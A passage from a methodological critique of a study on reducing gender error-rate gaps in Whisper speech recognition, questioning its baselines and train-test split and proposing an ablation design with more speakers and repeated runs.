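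The LibriSpeech baseline is uncertain for another reason. In an earlier study of training mixes, the same group reported WERs for unmodified Whisper small of 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men on the same test set. Here the figures are 7.31% and 7.91%, so men now have the higher error rate, although the model and recordings are the same. Differences in text standardisation or decoding probably explain the change. The gap shifted by more than 3 points, about 14 times as much as it did with contrastive training.

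### Were the test speakers new?

ElGhazaly and colleagues state that no speaker appears in more than one part of their Fair-Speech data. It isn't clear how they ensured this, since the public corpus has no speaker labels and they don't mention estimating speakers. Herron and colleagues based their own split on estimated speakers and describe it only as "likely speaker-disjoint".

The size of the training set is another reason for doubt. Fair-Speech has 14,422 recordings by women and 12,049 by men. The training set has 11,537 and 9,639, which is 80% of each to within one recording. Randomly choosing 80% of the recordings within each gender would produce exactly these numbers. Splitting by speaker probably wouldn't, because all of a person's recordings would have to go in the same set.

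If the split was by recording, the fine-tuned models would have been trained on most of the test speakers' voices, microphones and habits of phrasing. Part of the drop in the gap from 8.17 points could then come from learning to recognise particular men whom Whisper had transcribed badly, with no benefit for other men. If the split was by speaker, the test set would contain only about 27 men and 32 women, so the in-domain gap would depend heavily on which speakers were in it.

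### An experiment to isolate the contrastive term

Researchers could run plain fine-tuning once more, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and batches of 32. If the result resembled those of the balanced, augmented and contrastive models, the low learning rate would be enough to explain why those models did well, without much contribution from the three methods.

Isolating the contrastive term itself takes four versions, trained on the same recordings for the same number of steps:

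| Version | Recordings to transcribe | Positive in the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Originals | No contrastive loss |
| B | Originals | Same sentence, another voice of the same gender |
| C | Originals | Same sentence, a voice of the other gender |
| D | Originals and swapped copies | No contrastive loss |

Comparing B with A measures the effect of drawing together the representations of different voices, including any effects of XTTS-v2's artefacts. Comparing C with B shows whether it matters that the voices differ in gender. Comparing C with D shows whether the swapped copies help more in a contrastive loss than as ordinary training data. The transcription loss should have the same weight in every version, but the published formula lowers that weight from 1 to 0.8 when the contrastive weight rises from 0 to 0.2.

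Comparing the four methods at a single learning rate would be unfair, because the gap between methods can change with the rate. Zhu trained small language models to imitate a larger one at either every word position or a selected 5% of positions. Using every position had an advantage of 10.1 percentage points at one learning rate and 5.1 at half that rate. Zhu therefore recommends reporting every method at every rate. Each setting also needs repeated runs, since an apparent reversal in Zhu's ranking of methods disappeared when the number of runs per setting rose from one to three. Testing the four methods here at three learning rates, with five runs for each combination, would require 60 training runs of a fairly small model.

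The development data should include out-of-domain speech so that the choice of settings accounts for forgetting. EdAcc's development set is suitable because it shares no speakers with the test set. Fair-Speech would need a split based on estimated speaker identity, or researchers could train on a corpus with speaker labels instead.

The test would also need many more speakers. If the change in WER again has a standard deviation of 3 points among speakers, reliably detecting a half-point change in the gap would require about 565 speakers per gender. Common Voice has enough English speakers, though they read sentences aloud. Herron and colleagues also suggest synthetic voices, because two test recordings can then differ only in chosen speaker characteristics. The test would have to use a different synthesiser from the one used in training, because the recogniser might otherwise benefit from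 having learned that synthesiser's artefacts.

Finally, researchers would need to train a new gender probe, one that also receives the spoken words, to check whether the contrastive loss had changed the encoder as intended. They could train it on speakers from LibriSpeech but not Fair-Speech, because Veliche and colleagues released Fair-Speech under an agreement that forbids building models to predict its demographic labels. If version C narrowed the gap more than version B did, but gender was equally readable from both encoders, something other than gender invariance would have to explain the improvement.
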